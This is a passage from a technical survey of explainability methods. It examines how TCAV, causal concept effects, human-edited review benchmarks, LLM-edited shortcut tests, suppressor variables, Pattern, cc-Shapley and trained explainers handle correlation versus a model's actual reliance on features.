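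Association can enter at the second step, because the linear classifier will use anything that helps to separate the two sets. Suppose a layer has two units, one holding the signal s and the other the cue c from the earlier example, and the output is s alone, as in model B. If the concept pictures come from data in which the cue matches the signal in 90% of cases, the average activations are (0.9, 1) with the cue and (0.1, 0) without it. The vector from the second average to the first is (0.8, 1). Adding this vector to the activations raises the output by 0.8, entirely through the signal. We got the same 0.80 for model B by comparing cases, and the two calculations agree for any linear output.

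A trained linear classifier can avoid this by putting all its weight on the cue's unit, but only if that unit records the cue without noise. The noisier the unit, the more the classifier gains by also using the signal. Even a small positive weight on the signal makes S positive for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1.0.

A direction fitted to one concept can also capture others. Kim and colleagues, for example, fitted a direction to pictures of CEOs and sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such directions entangled and warns that the TCAV score for one concept may then include the effect of another.

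Choosing concept pictures carefully can prevent some of this. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with captions that named the object more reliably for some networks than for others. To fit the caption direction, they scrambled every pixel outside the caption so that the direction could not pick up the object. They estimated what each network relied on from its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network relied more on the object than on the caption, and TCAV gave the same result, even for the network whose training captions were always right.

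### The bar experiment

Goyal and colleagues generated pictures that each contain one bar. The bar's orientation is the label, and its colour, red or green, is the concept. Because they drew the pictures, they could redraw any bar in the other colour without changing its position or width. The average change in the network's output is the true effect of colour.

| | Colours balanced in both classes | 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars red |
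|---|---|---|
| True effect of colour | 0 | 0 |
| TCAV score for colour | 0 | 1.0 |

With enough training data, the network trained on biased pictures also learned to ignore colour, and made the same prediction for both versions of a bar. TCAV failed on this case, which is informative because colour was correlated with the label but the network did not rely on it.

The reason is less certain. Goyal and colleagues write that the correlation "probably" caused TCAV's error, but they report no test of this. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) presents the same explanation as established. A leaning direction would produce this result if the colour examples came from the biased data, but there is a rival explanation.

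Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, repeated the experiment with colour independent of orientation. (Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote both this paper and Goyal and colleagues'.) Their network classified every test picture correctly by orientation. TCAV still gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers, even without a correlation between colour and orientation. The sensitivities were small, but the TCAV score does not reflect their size. When Schrouff and colleagues refitted the directions on resampled pictures, the scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 instead of staying near 0.5.

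The two-unit example shows how this can happen. A direction fitted to a limited number of pictures will rarely point exactly along the cue's unit. If it leans slightly towards the signal by chance, the score is 1, and if it leans slightly away, the score is 0.

This makes the balanced control harder to interpret. On Kim and colleagues' scale, 0 means that the concept did not raise the class score for any picture, which is different from having no importance. Chance could have produced both the 0 and the 1.0, but it probably isn't the full explanation, because TCAV scores were all between 0.72 and 0.76 on three other datasets with a mild 60/40 imbalance. Those scores would fit a correlation that makes the colour direction lean one way more often, but not always. Refitting that direction many times on both sets of bars would help to distinguish chance from correlation. Chance alone should give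 a mixture of 0s and 1s on both sets, while correlation should give mostly 1s on the biased set.

Schrouff and colleagues fixed the sign problem by combining TCAV with Integrated Gradients and averaging the size of the effect. Irrelevant concepts then scored close to zero. However, their tests with known answers used uncorrelated data. Their method also fits the concept direction in the same way as TCAV, so if correlation in the data tilted that direction towards another concept, the tilt would remain. They list confounding among the method's limitations.

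In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) varied the correlation while keeping the network fixed. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a microscope artifact, then audited it on nine datasets in which the artifact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. One of the audit methods, a linear probe, measures how well a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer. Its score for the artifact rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total across 18 concepts. Two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high throughout but fluctuated without following the correlation.

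The probe's score therefore depends on association in the auditing data. The activation vectors also produced false alarms, but association alone does not explain their pattern. Rane and colleagues treat the network's true reliance on the artifact as zero because the artifact was absent from its training data, but a network can react to things it was not trained on. TCAV produced few false alarms on hand X-rays with a hospital tag, so these failures are not universal.

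### Intervening on a concept

Goyal and colleagues proposed to measure the causal concept effect directly. As defined earlier, it is the classifier's average output under do(C₀ = 1) minus its average output under do(C₀ = 0), where C₀ is the concept in question. To say what do(C₀ = 1) means for a picture, they need an account of how pictures arise:

(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε₁)

I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂)

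output = f(I)

A process h determines which concepts a scene contains, and a process g turns them into pixels, with random variation ε in each. In the causal graph, arrows run from every concept to the image and from the image to the output, and a dashed line joins concepts that may occur together. The intervention overwrites the concept C₀ after h has run, which removes the dashed line to C₀ but leaves the other concepts and the arrows unchanged. This assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails if two concepts exclude each other.

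Measuring the effect of a pixel requires only the classifier f. We overwrite one number, leave the others alone, and run f, so the intervention is exact. A concept such as "car" is not an input to f. To remove a car from a street scene, someone has to decide what the road behind it looks like and what happens to its shadow, and different choices can give different effects. The causal concept effect therefore depends on g as well as f. We know g for drawn bars but not for ordinary photographs.

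Statistical adjustment is not a good substitute. It would require accounting for everything that influences both the concept and the rest of the image, which Goyal and colleagues consider hopeless in most cases. They approximated g with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's own training data. It consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which draws a picture from a code, a class label and a concept value. They used it in two ways:

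- The decoder estimate draws pairs of pictures from random codes, with and without the concept, and compares the classifier's outputs.
- The encoder-decoder estimate encodes a real picture, redraws it with the concept switched, and compares the output with that for the original.

The VAE can learn the correlation it is supposed to remove. If bicycles usually appear beside cars in the training data, a decoder used to add a bicycle may also add a car, and the estimated effect of the bicycle will then include the effect of the car. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to reduce confounding but not remove it completely.

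They compared the estimates with the true effect on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. The second column gives the share of images in each class that have the concept (red bars or the pasted object).

| Data | Share with concept | True effect | Decoder | Encoder-decoder | Comparing cases | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
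| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Rooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Rooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The decoder estimate was always within about 0.06 of the true effect. The encoder-decoder estimate did much worse on the more strongly correlated data, where it was usually about half the true effect and once was 0.04 instead of 0.39. Unfortunately, this is the version that can explain a particular picture. Comparing cases overstated the effect every time. In the first row it gave 0.21 for a network that ignores colour, close to the 0.20 that the imbalance alone would produce in a perfect classifier. TCAV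 uses a different scale, but its scores are a poor guide to the size of an effect. It returned 1.0 for a true effect of 0.58 here and for a true effect of zero in the 90/10 experiment.

Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When two classes were easier to tell apart, the networks tended to ignore the pasted object. A network is therefore more likely to rely on a feature that merely correlates with a class when the class itself is hard to recognise.

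As a check, they also added a meaningless mark to a random half of a set of digit images. The mark's estimated effect was 0.003, close to the expected zero. But this check cannot detect an inherited correlation, because the mark was not correlated with anything. They also compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another generative model, on photographs of faces, where the true effect of blonde hair is unknown. The results were similar, but two generative models could make the same mistake.

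### Do explanations of single pictures avoid the problem?

Goyal and colleagues claim that most explanations of single pictures avoid confounding. This is true of gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and occlusion with a grey square. But these methods score pixels, and a person still has to infer the concept. In the bar pictures, colour and orientation occupy the same pixels, so a bright bar on a saliency map does not show which one the network uses unless the analyst examines the colour channels separately. People can misread maps even when the two concepts are in different places. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people saliency maps from the caption networks and asked how important the object and the caption were. People ranked the two correctly only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

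Their exception for methods that fill in pixels using a model of the data is also justified, and the kind of error depends on what the method measures. In the earlier example, model B's output was still 0.9 after the signal was removed and filled in from the cue. A method that scores each feature by how much the output falls when it is missing will correctly give the cue zero, but will give the signal only 0.1, instead of the 0.5 it would get if the replacement ignored the cue. A method that scores each feature by how much of the output remains when only that feature is kept will give the cue 0.9 and the signal 1, so the cue will look almost as important as the signal, although the model ignores it.

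The exception also covers more than infilled pixels. Observational Shapley values explain single predictions, and they assigned credit to body mass index in a model that did not use it. Goyal and colleagues' encoder-decoder estimate also uses a model of the data to alter a single picture, and its average over many pictures was off by as much as 0.35.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

For text, a person can make the edits instead of a generative model. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, an editor might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" but leave the complaint about a rude waiter unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then judged each aspect, and for 99%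 of the edits the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

An aspect's effect on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two versions of a review. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict star ratings from a set with only one version of each review, so that it could not learn the effects from the edits. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average and human ratings by 1.84. For service, BERT's rating rose by 1.42 stars and human ratings by only 0.98, so BERT relied on service more than the human ratings justified.

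They then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit. One measure, the cosine error, is 0 if the predicted change across the five ratings has the same direction as the true change and 1 if the two are unrelated.

| Method | Cosine error |
|---|---|
| INLP, which removes a concept from the internal representation | 0.59 |
| Matched review | 0.61 |
| Comparing cases | 0.72 |
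| TCAV | 1.00 |
| Random guess | 1.00 |

The matched-review method finds another real review with the aspect values that the edited review should have, and uses the model's output for that review. It was meant as a simple baseline, but it did better than most of the explanation methods. Unlike a plain comparison of cases, it keeps the other three aspects the same, but it could not do this for an unlabelled cue.

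TCAV's poor score is weak evidence that correlations distorted its predictions, because the test gave it no information about whether an edit made the food better or worse. If the test includes edits in both directions, a prediction that is right for one edit will be wrong for the reverse, and the errors will average about 1 even if the concept direction is good.

Human edits are not perfect interventions either, and *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) calls them "approximate counterfactuals". One review was edited once to make the ambiance negative and once to hide it. The first edit reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", and the second has "loved" instead of "hated". The two versions should differ only in ambiance, but their overall ratings were one star and five. Of 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal, most differed by at most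 one star in their final rating. That is fairly consistent, but one star is more than the average effect of restaurant noise on the rating.

### Shortcuts checked with edits from a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated both the search for cues and the editing. Their main task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model GPT-4o suggested patterns that might reveal the answer and wrote a short program to check for each one. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data reduced 625 candidates to 10 patterns associated with a label.

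The next stage used existing examples to look for signs that the classifiers relied on the patterns. It selected sentence pairs that contained a pattern but did not have the label associated with it, and tested whether the classifier still predicted that label unusually often. This happened for all 10 patterns with both BERT and the related model RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava did not count this as proof of reliance, because those examples could differ in other ways.

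GPT-4o therefore rewrote sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer, and a second language model checked the answer. A pattern counted as verified if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant. Nine of the 10 passed on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows four of them. The odds ratio measures the association in the data by dividing the odds of the label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent.

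| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average drop on BERT | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | Neither |

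Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a strong association does not guarantee reliance. The principle is right, but the row is a poor example. Its average drop was larger than that of some patterns that passed the test, and it failed because there were only 27 pairs. By their own calculation, a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time.

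The third row is much better evidence. Removing the pattern clearly affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). The association in the data cannot explain this difference, since the data and the edits were the same for both models.

Comparing the models also helps show where flawed edits might explain the results. In a human audit of 50 edits for this task, five had slightly changed the correct answer, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turn a contradiction into something else, a classifier that responds properly to meaning could lower its probability of contradiction by up to 10 points on average without using negation as a shortcut, which is more than the 7.9-point drop for negation. Such errors should affect both models, so they are unlikely to explain a response seen only in BERT, but they could explain one seen in both.

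When a sentence contained several verified patterns, the editor removed them together, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. On a second task, detecting toxic comments, all 10 patterns passed with joint removal, but one failed on BERT when the editor had to remove it and preserve the others.

Finally, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent". None of the 13 patterns they could test passed, and the average drops were below one point. They conclude that the classifier does not exploit these words as shortcuts. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so "terrible" had to be replaced with something equally negative, or other negative words had to keep the review negative without it. A classifier that relies heavily on negative words would hardly change its output after such an edit.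 Measuring its reliance on "terrible" would require removing the word and changing nothing else, even if that made the review less negative.

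## Suppressor variables: features the model needs although they say nothing about the label

Suppose one electrode on a person's head records a brain signal mixed with noise from the heartbeat, and a second electrode records only the heartbeat. The second recording contains no information about the brain signal, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise. A feature that is uninformative on its own but improves a prediction by removing noise from another feature is called a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used this example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013) to warn neuroscientists against using a model's weights to infer where a brain process takes place. Members of the same group later developed this warning into a general criticism of explanation methods.

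A suppressor is therefore a case of reliance without association, one of the two kinds of case that can tell the accounts apart.

### A worked example

Let y and d be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is y, and the model f reads two inputs:

x₁ = y + d

x₂ = d

f = x₁ − x₂ = y

The model is always right. Its second input is independent of the label but has a weight of −1.

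Take a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, so that d = 1 and y = 0. The output is 0, which is also the average output. As before, the Shapley values depend on v, the expected output when we know only some of the features:

| Features known | v, observational | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | ½ | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the interventional column, the unknown input keeps its usual mean of 0, so the outputs are 1 − 0 and 0 − 1. In the observational column, knowing that x₁ = 1 makes us expect y = ½, since y and d contribute equally to x₁ on average. Knowing x₂ says nothing about y, so the expectation stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives:

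- Interventional: φ₁ = ½ [(1 − 0) + (0 − (−1))] = 1 and φ₂ = ½ [(−1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = −1.
- Observational: φ₁ = ½ [(½ − 0) + (0 − 0)] = 0.25 and φ₂ = ½ [(0 − 0) + (0 − ½)] = −0.25.

Both variants credit the suppressor x₂, even though it has no association with the label. The interventional value comes from the model's weight on x₂. The observational value arises because x₂ becomes informative once we know x₁: we would guess ½ for y from x₁ alone, and learning that the noise was 1 lowers the guess to 0.

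The observational value is still a poor indicator of how much a model relies on a feature. The simpler model f = x₁ does not use x₂, so for the same input the interventional value of x₂ is 0. The observational value is 0.5, because x₂ is correlated with x₁. The observational variant therefore gives x₂ twice as much credit in this model as in the one that relies on it.

Comparing a model's average output between cases with different values of a suppressor can completely miss the model's reliance on it. For f = x₁ − x₂, the average output is 0 both among cases with x₂ = 1 and among cases with x₂ = 0. Raising x₂ alone from 0 to 1 would lower the output by 1, but cases with a higher x₂ also have a higher x₁, and the two effects cancel. The comparison can still reveal reliance on a cue that is unrelated to both the label and the other inputs.

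### From brain recordings to a general criterion

A suppressor can have the largest weight in a model. In another example from Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper, the two classes differ in the first channel but not in the second, and the noise in the channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel helps, since using both channels raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92, but a surgeon who used the weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

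Wilming, Budding and colleagues extended the criticism to saliency maps in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). They distinguished between features that are "important" because they influence the model's decision and features that are "important" because they are statistically related to the label. They argued that people usually assume the second meaning when they see an explanation, and that a feature with no statistical relation to the label should not count as important.

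To test methods against this definition, Wilming and colleagues generated 8-by-8-pixel images. A class-dependent signal affected the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper-left and upper-right corners. A linear classifier could therefore use the upper-right corner to remove the distractor from the upper-left. They trained classifiers on 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths and counted it as an error when a method assigned importance to pixels without the signal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LIME levelled off at about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and records the loss of accuracy. SHAP (in its observational variant) and LRP did moderately well. Pattern and some related methods came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

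This experiment, too, favors one method by design. The benchmark defines the right answer as association with the label, which Pattern estimates directly, so a method that perfectly reported the model's reliance on each feature would be marked down for every suppressor. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two versions of Pattern for neural networks, were among the top scorers, but their maps for a single picture closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the picture. Wilming and colleagues concluded that the overall statistics of the training data dominated these maps.

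In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) used algebra instead of simulation to derive how much credit each method gives a suppressor in a two-feature problem similar to the worked example. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both variants of SHAP all gave it credit, as did counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

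Pattern, M-plots and FIRM were among the methods that gave the suppressor zero. Pattern uses the covariance between a feature and the output. An M-plot shows the model's average output among cases with each value of a feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. All three compare cases, one feature at a time. They give the suppressor zero for the same reason that comparing cases missed the model's reliance on x₂ above. Comparing cases also gave 0.80 to a cue that model B ignored.

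Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, build their case on the requirement that Wilming and colleagues had proposed in 2021. They call it the statistical association property:

eⱼ indicates importance ⇒ xⱼ is not independent of y

Here eⱼ is the attribution of feature xⱼ, and y is the label. A method must not give significant attribution to a feature that isn't associated with the label. Because the arrow points only one way, the method may still give zero attribution to an associated feature.

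### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Popular attribution methods credit features that are independent of the label.
2. People use attributions to check models and data, to make scientific discoveries, and to find out what to change in order to get a different outcome.
3. These uses all assume that a highlighted feature is associated with the label.
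4. Popular methods therefore cannot reliably serve these uses.

The algebra establishes the first premise, at least for simple models. Suppressors are also easy to imagine in real data. If a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age, then a good model will use age to correct for that rise. Wilming and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and that the effect may differ considerably between fields.

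The second premise is also accurate, but the third is only partly true. It holds for a scientist looking for genes related to a disease, who would waste time on a suppressor, and for someone who wants to change a real-world outcome, since changing a suppressor would not affect it.

A person checking a model often wants to know what its output depends on. In the worked example, it depends on x₂. If the second electrode comes loose and records 0, the model outputs y + d and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than guessing 0 every time. An explanation that gave x₂ no credit would hide this weakness. For this purpose, crediting a suppressor is correct, and a false alarm would be credit for a feature that doesn't affect the output. The complaint about crediting suppressors then applies only to people who read the map as evidence about the label.

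In their 2021 paper, Wilming and colleagues considered this reply and accepted that influence on the output may be useful for debugging. They called it insufficient, however, because a suppressor and the feature it corrects are correlated and "cannot be manipulated independently". Changing only one would produce inputs that do not follow the distribution of the training data. The earlier example of two identical features showed that this can be a problem, but it doesn't arise in the worked example. Changing x₂ from 1 to 0 while x₁ stays at 1 gives the input for a case with y = 1 and d = 0. Such cases are common, and the model's new output of 1 is correct for them.

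Haufe and colleagues go further in the 2024 paper and question whether such a model "uses" x₂. Its output is independent of x₂, and they say that intervening on x₂ would not affect the output. That is true if the intervention changes the person's heartbeat, which both electrodes record, but changing the second input alone, such as by unplugging its electrode, does affect the output. Reliance, as defined for a program's inputs, concerns this second kind of intervention.

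They argue more convincingly that an auditor who knows only that a model relies on a feature does not yet know whether removing it would help. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. It may be using an association between sex and job performance in the data, or it may be using sex to remove a bias from another input. Deleting the feature would stop the direct use in the first case, but in the second it would introduce the dependence on sex that the auditor wants to avoid. In the worked example, a model without x₂ has to use x₁ alone, so its output varies with d.

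The same uncertainty applies to watermarks. Clark and colleagues suggest in *Feature salience* that a network could use a watermark to remove the watermark's traces from the image of the animal underneath, even if watermarks are equally common in pictures of cats and dogs.

The auditor therefore needs to know about association as well as reliance, but a single number does not have to measure both. Anyone with the data can compute the association between a feature and the label without an explanation method. Wilming and colleagues suggested in 2021 that it may be useful to filter the features a conventional method highlights, keeping those that are also associated with the label. The features kept would be likely shortcuts, and the other highlighted features would be candidate suppressors. This approach measures reliance and association separately before combining them, which seems better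 than requiring attributions to satisfy the association property by design.

### Why deletion tests reward crediting suppressors

Researchers often evaluate explanation methods by deleting the features that a method rates highly and measuring how much the model's performance falls. If it falls a lot, they call the method faithful. "Pixel flipping" is a common version of this test for images.

In the worked example, setting x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and setting x₁ to zero raises it to 2. Shuffling instead raises the error to 2 for x₂ and 4 for x₁. By both tests, the suppressor x₂ is half as important as x₁, the feature that carries the signal. A method that assigned x₂ zero importance would therefore appear to have missed an important feature. Wilming and colleagues derived the same kind of result in 2023, and argued that such tests cannot validate explanations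 because the tests, like the methods, tend to assign importance to suppressors.

This criticism is right about association, since no deletion test can show that a feature is related to the label. But the tests correctly reward explanations that credit x₂ when the question is what the model relies on, because the model performs worse without x₂.

Some deletion tests train a new model after removing the features, to avoid evaluating the old model on inputs unlike its training data. The suppressor still matters in these tests, because without x₂ the best prediction of y is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. But retraining tests whether the label can be predicted without the feature, not whether the original model used it. If the data contained an exact copy of x₂, the new model could use the copy and do as well as the old one, even if the old one had used x₂ and ignored the copy.

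### What Pattern and PatternGAM measure

Haufe and colleagues proposed Pattern in 2013 as a remedy for linear models. It replaces the weight of each feature with

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f)

For f = x₁ − x₂, the values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They show which channels contain the signal the model has extracted, which is what a neuroscientist wants to know.

But Pattern depends on the association between a feature and the model's output, so it doesn't measure reliance. It gives x₂ a value of 0.5 for the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. That value also violates the statistical association property, because x₂ is independent of the label. Haufe and colleagues noted that a pattern is only as correct as the signal the model extracts, and the output of f = x₁ still contains the noise.

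In the earlier example with a binary signal and cue, the covariance of the cue with the output is 0.22 for model A, which uses the cue, and 0.20 for model B, which does not. Each covariance is the difference found by comparing cases (0.88 for A and 0.80 for B) multiplied by the cue's variance of 0.25. Pattern avoids assigning importance to suppressors, but it would wrongly indicate that model B uses the cue.

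*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends Pattern to generalised additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and add up the results. Its method, PatternGAM, first divides the covariance between a feature's curve and the model's output by the variance of the output. The result is zero if the curve is flat, because the model ignores the feature, or if the curve is uncorrelated with the output, as it is for x₂ in f = x₁ − x₂. This first step therefore combines the two questions, since its result is nonzero only for features that are both used by the model and associated with its output.

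Because the size of this covariance is hard to interpret, PatternGAM then fits a separate logistic regression to each curve and uses the result to rescale it. The rescaled curve shows how well the feature predicts the label on its own, so it mainly measures association. If the original curve is nearly flat, rescaling can make a feature that the model hardly uses look important.

Slides on the work by Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of curve and show differences that either kind alone would miss, using a model that predicts death from hospital records in the MIMIC-IV database. The model used some features that were uninformative alone and ignored others that were informative alone. It used a third group, of somewhat informative features, in the opposite direction from their own association with death.

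### When the information is in the combination

Requiring each feature to be associated with the label excludes features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 if two fair coin flips match and 0 otherwise. Each flip is independent of the label, but together they determine it. Under the statistical association property, neither flip would receive credit, leaving a perfect prediction unexplained.

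Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, ran into this issue with a more complicated example:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The best model uses x₃ to remove d from the other two features. LIME, KernelSHAP and gradients all assigned importance to x₃, while Gjølbye and colleagues' own method, PatternLocal, assigned it almost none. PatternLocal fits a linear approximation to the model near one input and then applies Pattern to nearby training data.

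They count this as a success, and x₃ is indeed the suppressor. But x₁ and x₂ are also independent of the label when taken one at a time, and PatternLocal gives them credit, so it violates the association property as stated. Loosening the property to include features that are informative in combination would allow credit for x₁ and x₂, but also for x₃, since x₃ is informative once the others are known.

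PatternLocal uses the output of its linear approximation rather than the true label because, according to Gjølbye and colleagues, using the label "would explain the task, not the model". But the method measures how features vary with that output in the data, so it can still give credit to correlated features.

### cc-Shapley and the causes of the data

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge to separate suppressors from features that are informative in combination. They give an example in which a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for signs of diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast:

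glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate intake at breakfast is independent of diabetes, but it helps a doctor diagnose diabetes once the glucose level is known. If the glucose reading is 130, diabetes is almost certain with an intake of 20 and very unlikely with an intake of 100, because the large breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

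The problem comes from glucose being a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. Learning the value of a common effect creates an association between its causes. Setting its value does not, because the causes no longer determine it. cc-Shapley therefore averages the following quantity over the sets S of other features, with the usual Shapley weights:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

We observe the feature Xⱼ but set the features in S by intervention. In the worked example, setting x₁ breaks its connection to y and d, so x₂ carries no information about y whether x₁ is set or unknown, and x₂ gets a value of 0. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature with no open path to the label in the causal graph gets a value of 0. Two coin flips that cause the label still get credit, because setting one leaves the other informative about the label.

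The cc-Shapley formula contains the label Y but no model f. Its values therefore describe the data and their causes, and two models trained for the same task would get the same values even if they relied on different features. Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values use the model's output instead, and Martin and Haufe confirm that these still give carbohydrates negative credit.

The next table compares the values for x₂ in the two models from the worked example, at the input x₁ = x₂ = 1. For PatternGAM, it shows the covariance before rescaling.

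| | f = x₁ − x₂ | f = x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of x₂ in the model | −1 | 0 |
| Association of x₂ with the label | 0 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value | −1 | 0 |
| Observational Shapley value | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Pattern | 0 | 0.5 |
| PatternGAM | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 |

Only the interventional Shapley value matches the weight in both models. PatternGAM and cc-Shapley match the association, but an engineer could not learn from either that the first model fails when the second electrode comes loose.

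Martin and Haufe also tested their approach on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems. When a second feature was mainly a common effect on the paths between the first feature and the label, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient substantially, but setting it barely changed the coefficient. The theory predicts this, but the test was not trivial because an algorithm had to infer the causal graph from the data.

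In most applications, finding the right graph is harder and may require expert knowledge. The method also requires two new models for every feature and every set S, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Images pose a more basic problem. The same pixel can show an ear in one picture and grass in another, so it has no fixed place in a causal graph. Martin and Haufe say that applying causal methods to images would first require learning variables with a stable meaning, which they did not attempt.

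## Explainers that are themselves trained

Shapley values, occlusion and LIME run the model many times for each explanation. To save time, some researchers train a second network, the explainer, which takes an input and returns all of its attributions in one pass. After about two and a half hours of training, *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) explained 1,000 photographs in under three seconds, while KernelSHAP took 18 hours.

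Correlations in the data can enter a trained explainer's explanations through both the quantity it learns to predict and the features it uses to make the prediction.

### What each explainer learns to predict

L2X, from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trains two networks together. The selector sees the whole input and picks k features. The predictor sees only those features, with zeros in place of the others, and tries to reproduce the output of the model being explained. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

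E[log Q(Y | x_S)]

where Y is the model's output, S is the set of selected features and Q is the probability from the predictor. Up to a constant, this is a lower bound on the mutual information between the selected features and the output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

L2X is therefore trained to select features that predict the model's output. It runs the model only on complete, unaltered inputs, so it never measures what happens when a feature changes. Suppose a model outputs the majority vote of three independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a cue that the model ignores matches the majority in 90% of cases. A single vote matches the majority in only 75%. If L2X may select one feature, the cue is the best choice whenever it matches the majority. If L2X may select two, it no longer selects the cue, because two votes that agree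 determine the majority.

CXPlain has a different target. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, mask each feature in turn, usually with zero or its mean, and record how much the model's error grows:

Δεᵢ = L(y, f(x without i)) − L(y, f(x))

Here L is the loss and y is the true label. Schwab and Karlen scale these differences to add up to 1 and train the explainer to predict them from the input alone. They took the idea from the economist Clive Granger, who counted one variable as a cause of another if leaving it out makes the other harder to predict. Granger's test concerns predictive information, but masking an input to a fixed model is an intervention. If the model ignores a feature, masking that feature changes nothing, so the explainer's target for it is exactly zero.

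The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the target as a feature's causal contribution to the model's output, but more exactly it is the contribution to the model's accuracy. In model A from the earlier example, which outputs 0.6s + 0.4c, a cue without the signal raises the output to 0.4 when the label is 0. Masking the cue reduces the squared error from 0.16 to 0, so Δε is negative even though the model relies on the cue as usual.

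FastSHAP predicts Shapley values without needing any correct ones to learn from. It draws random sets of features S and minimises

E[(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x))²]

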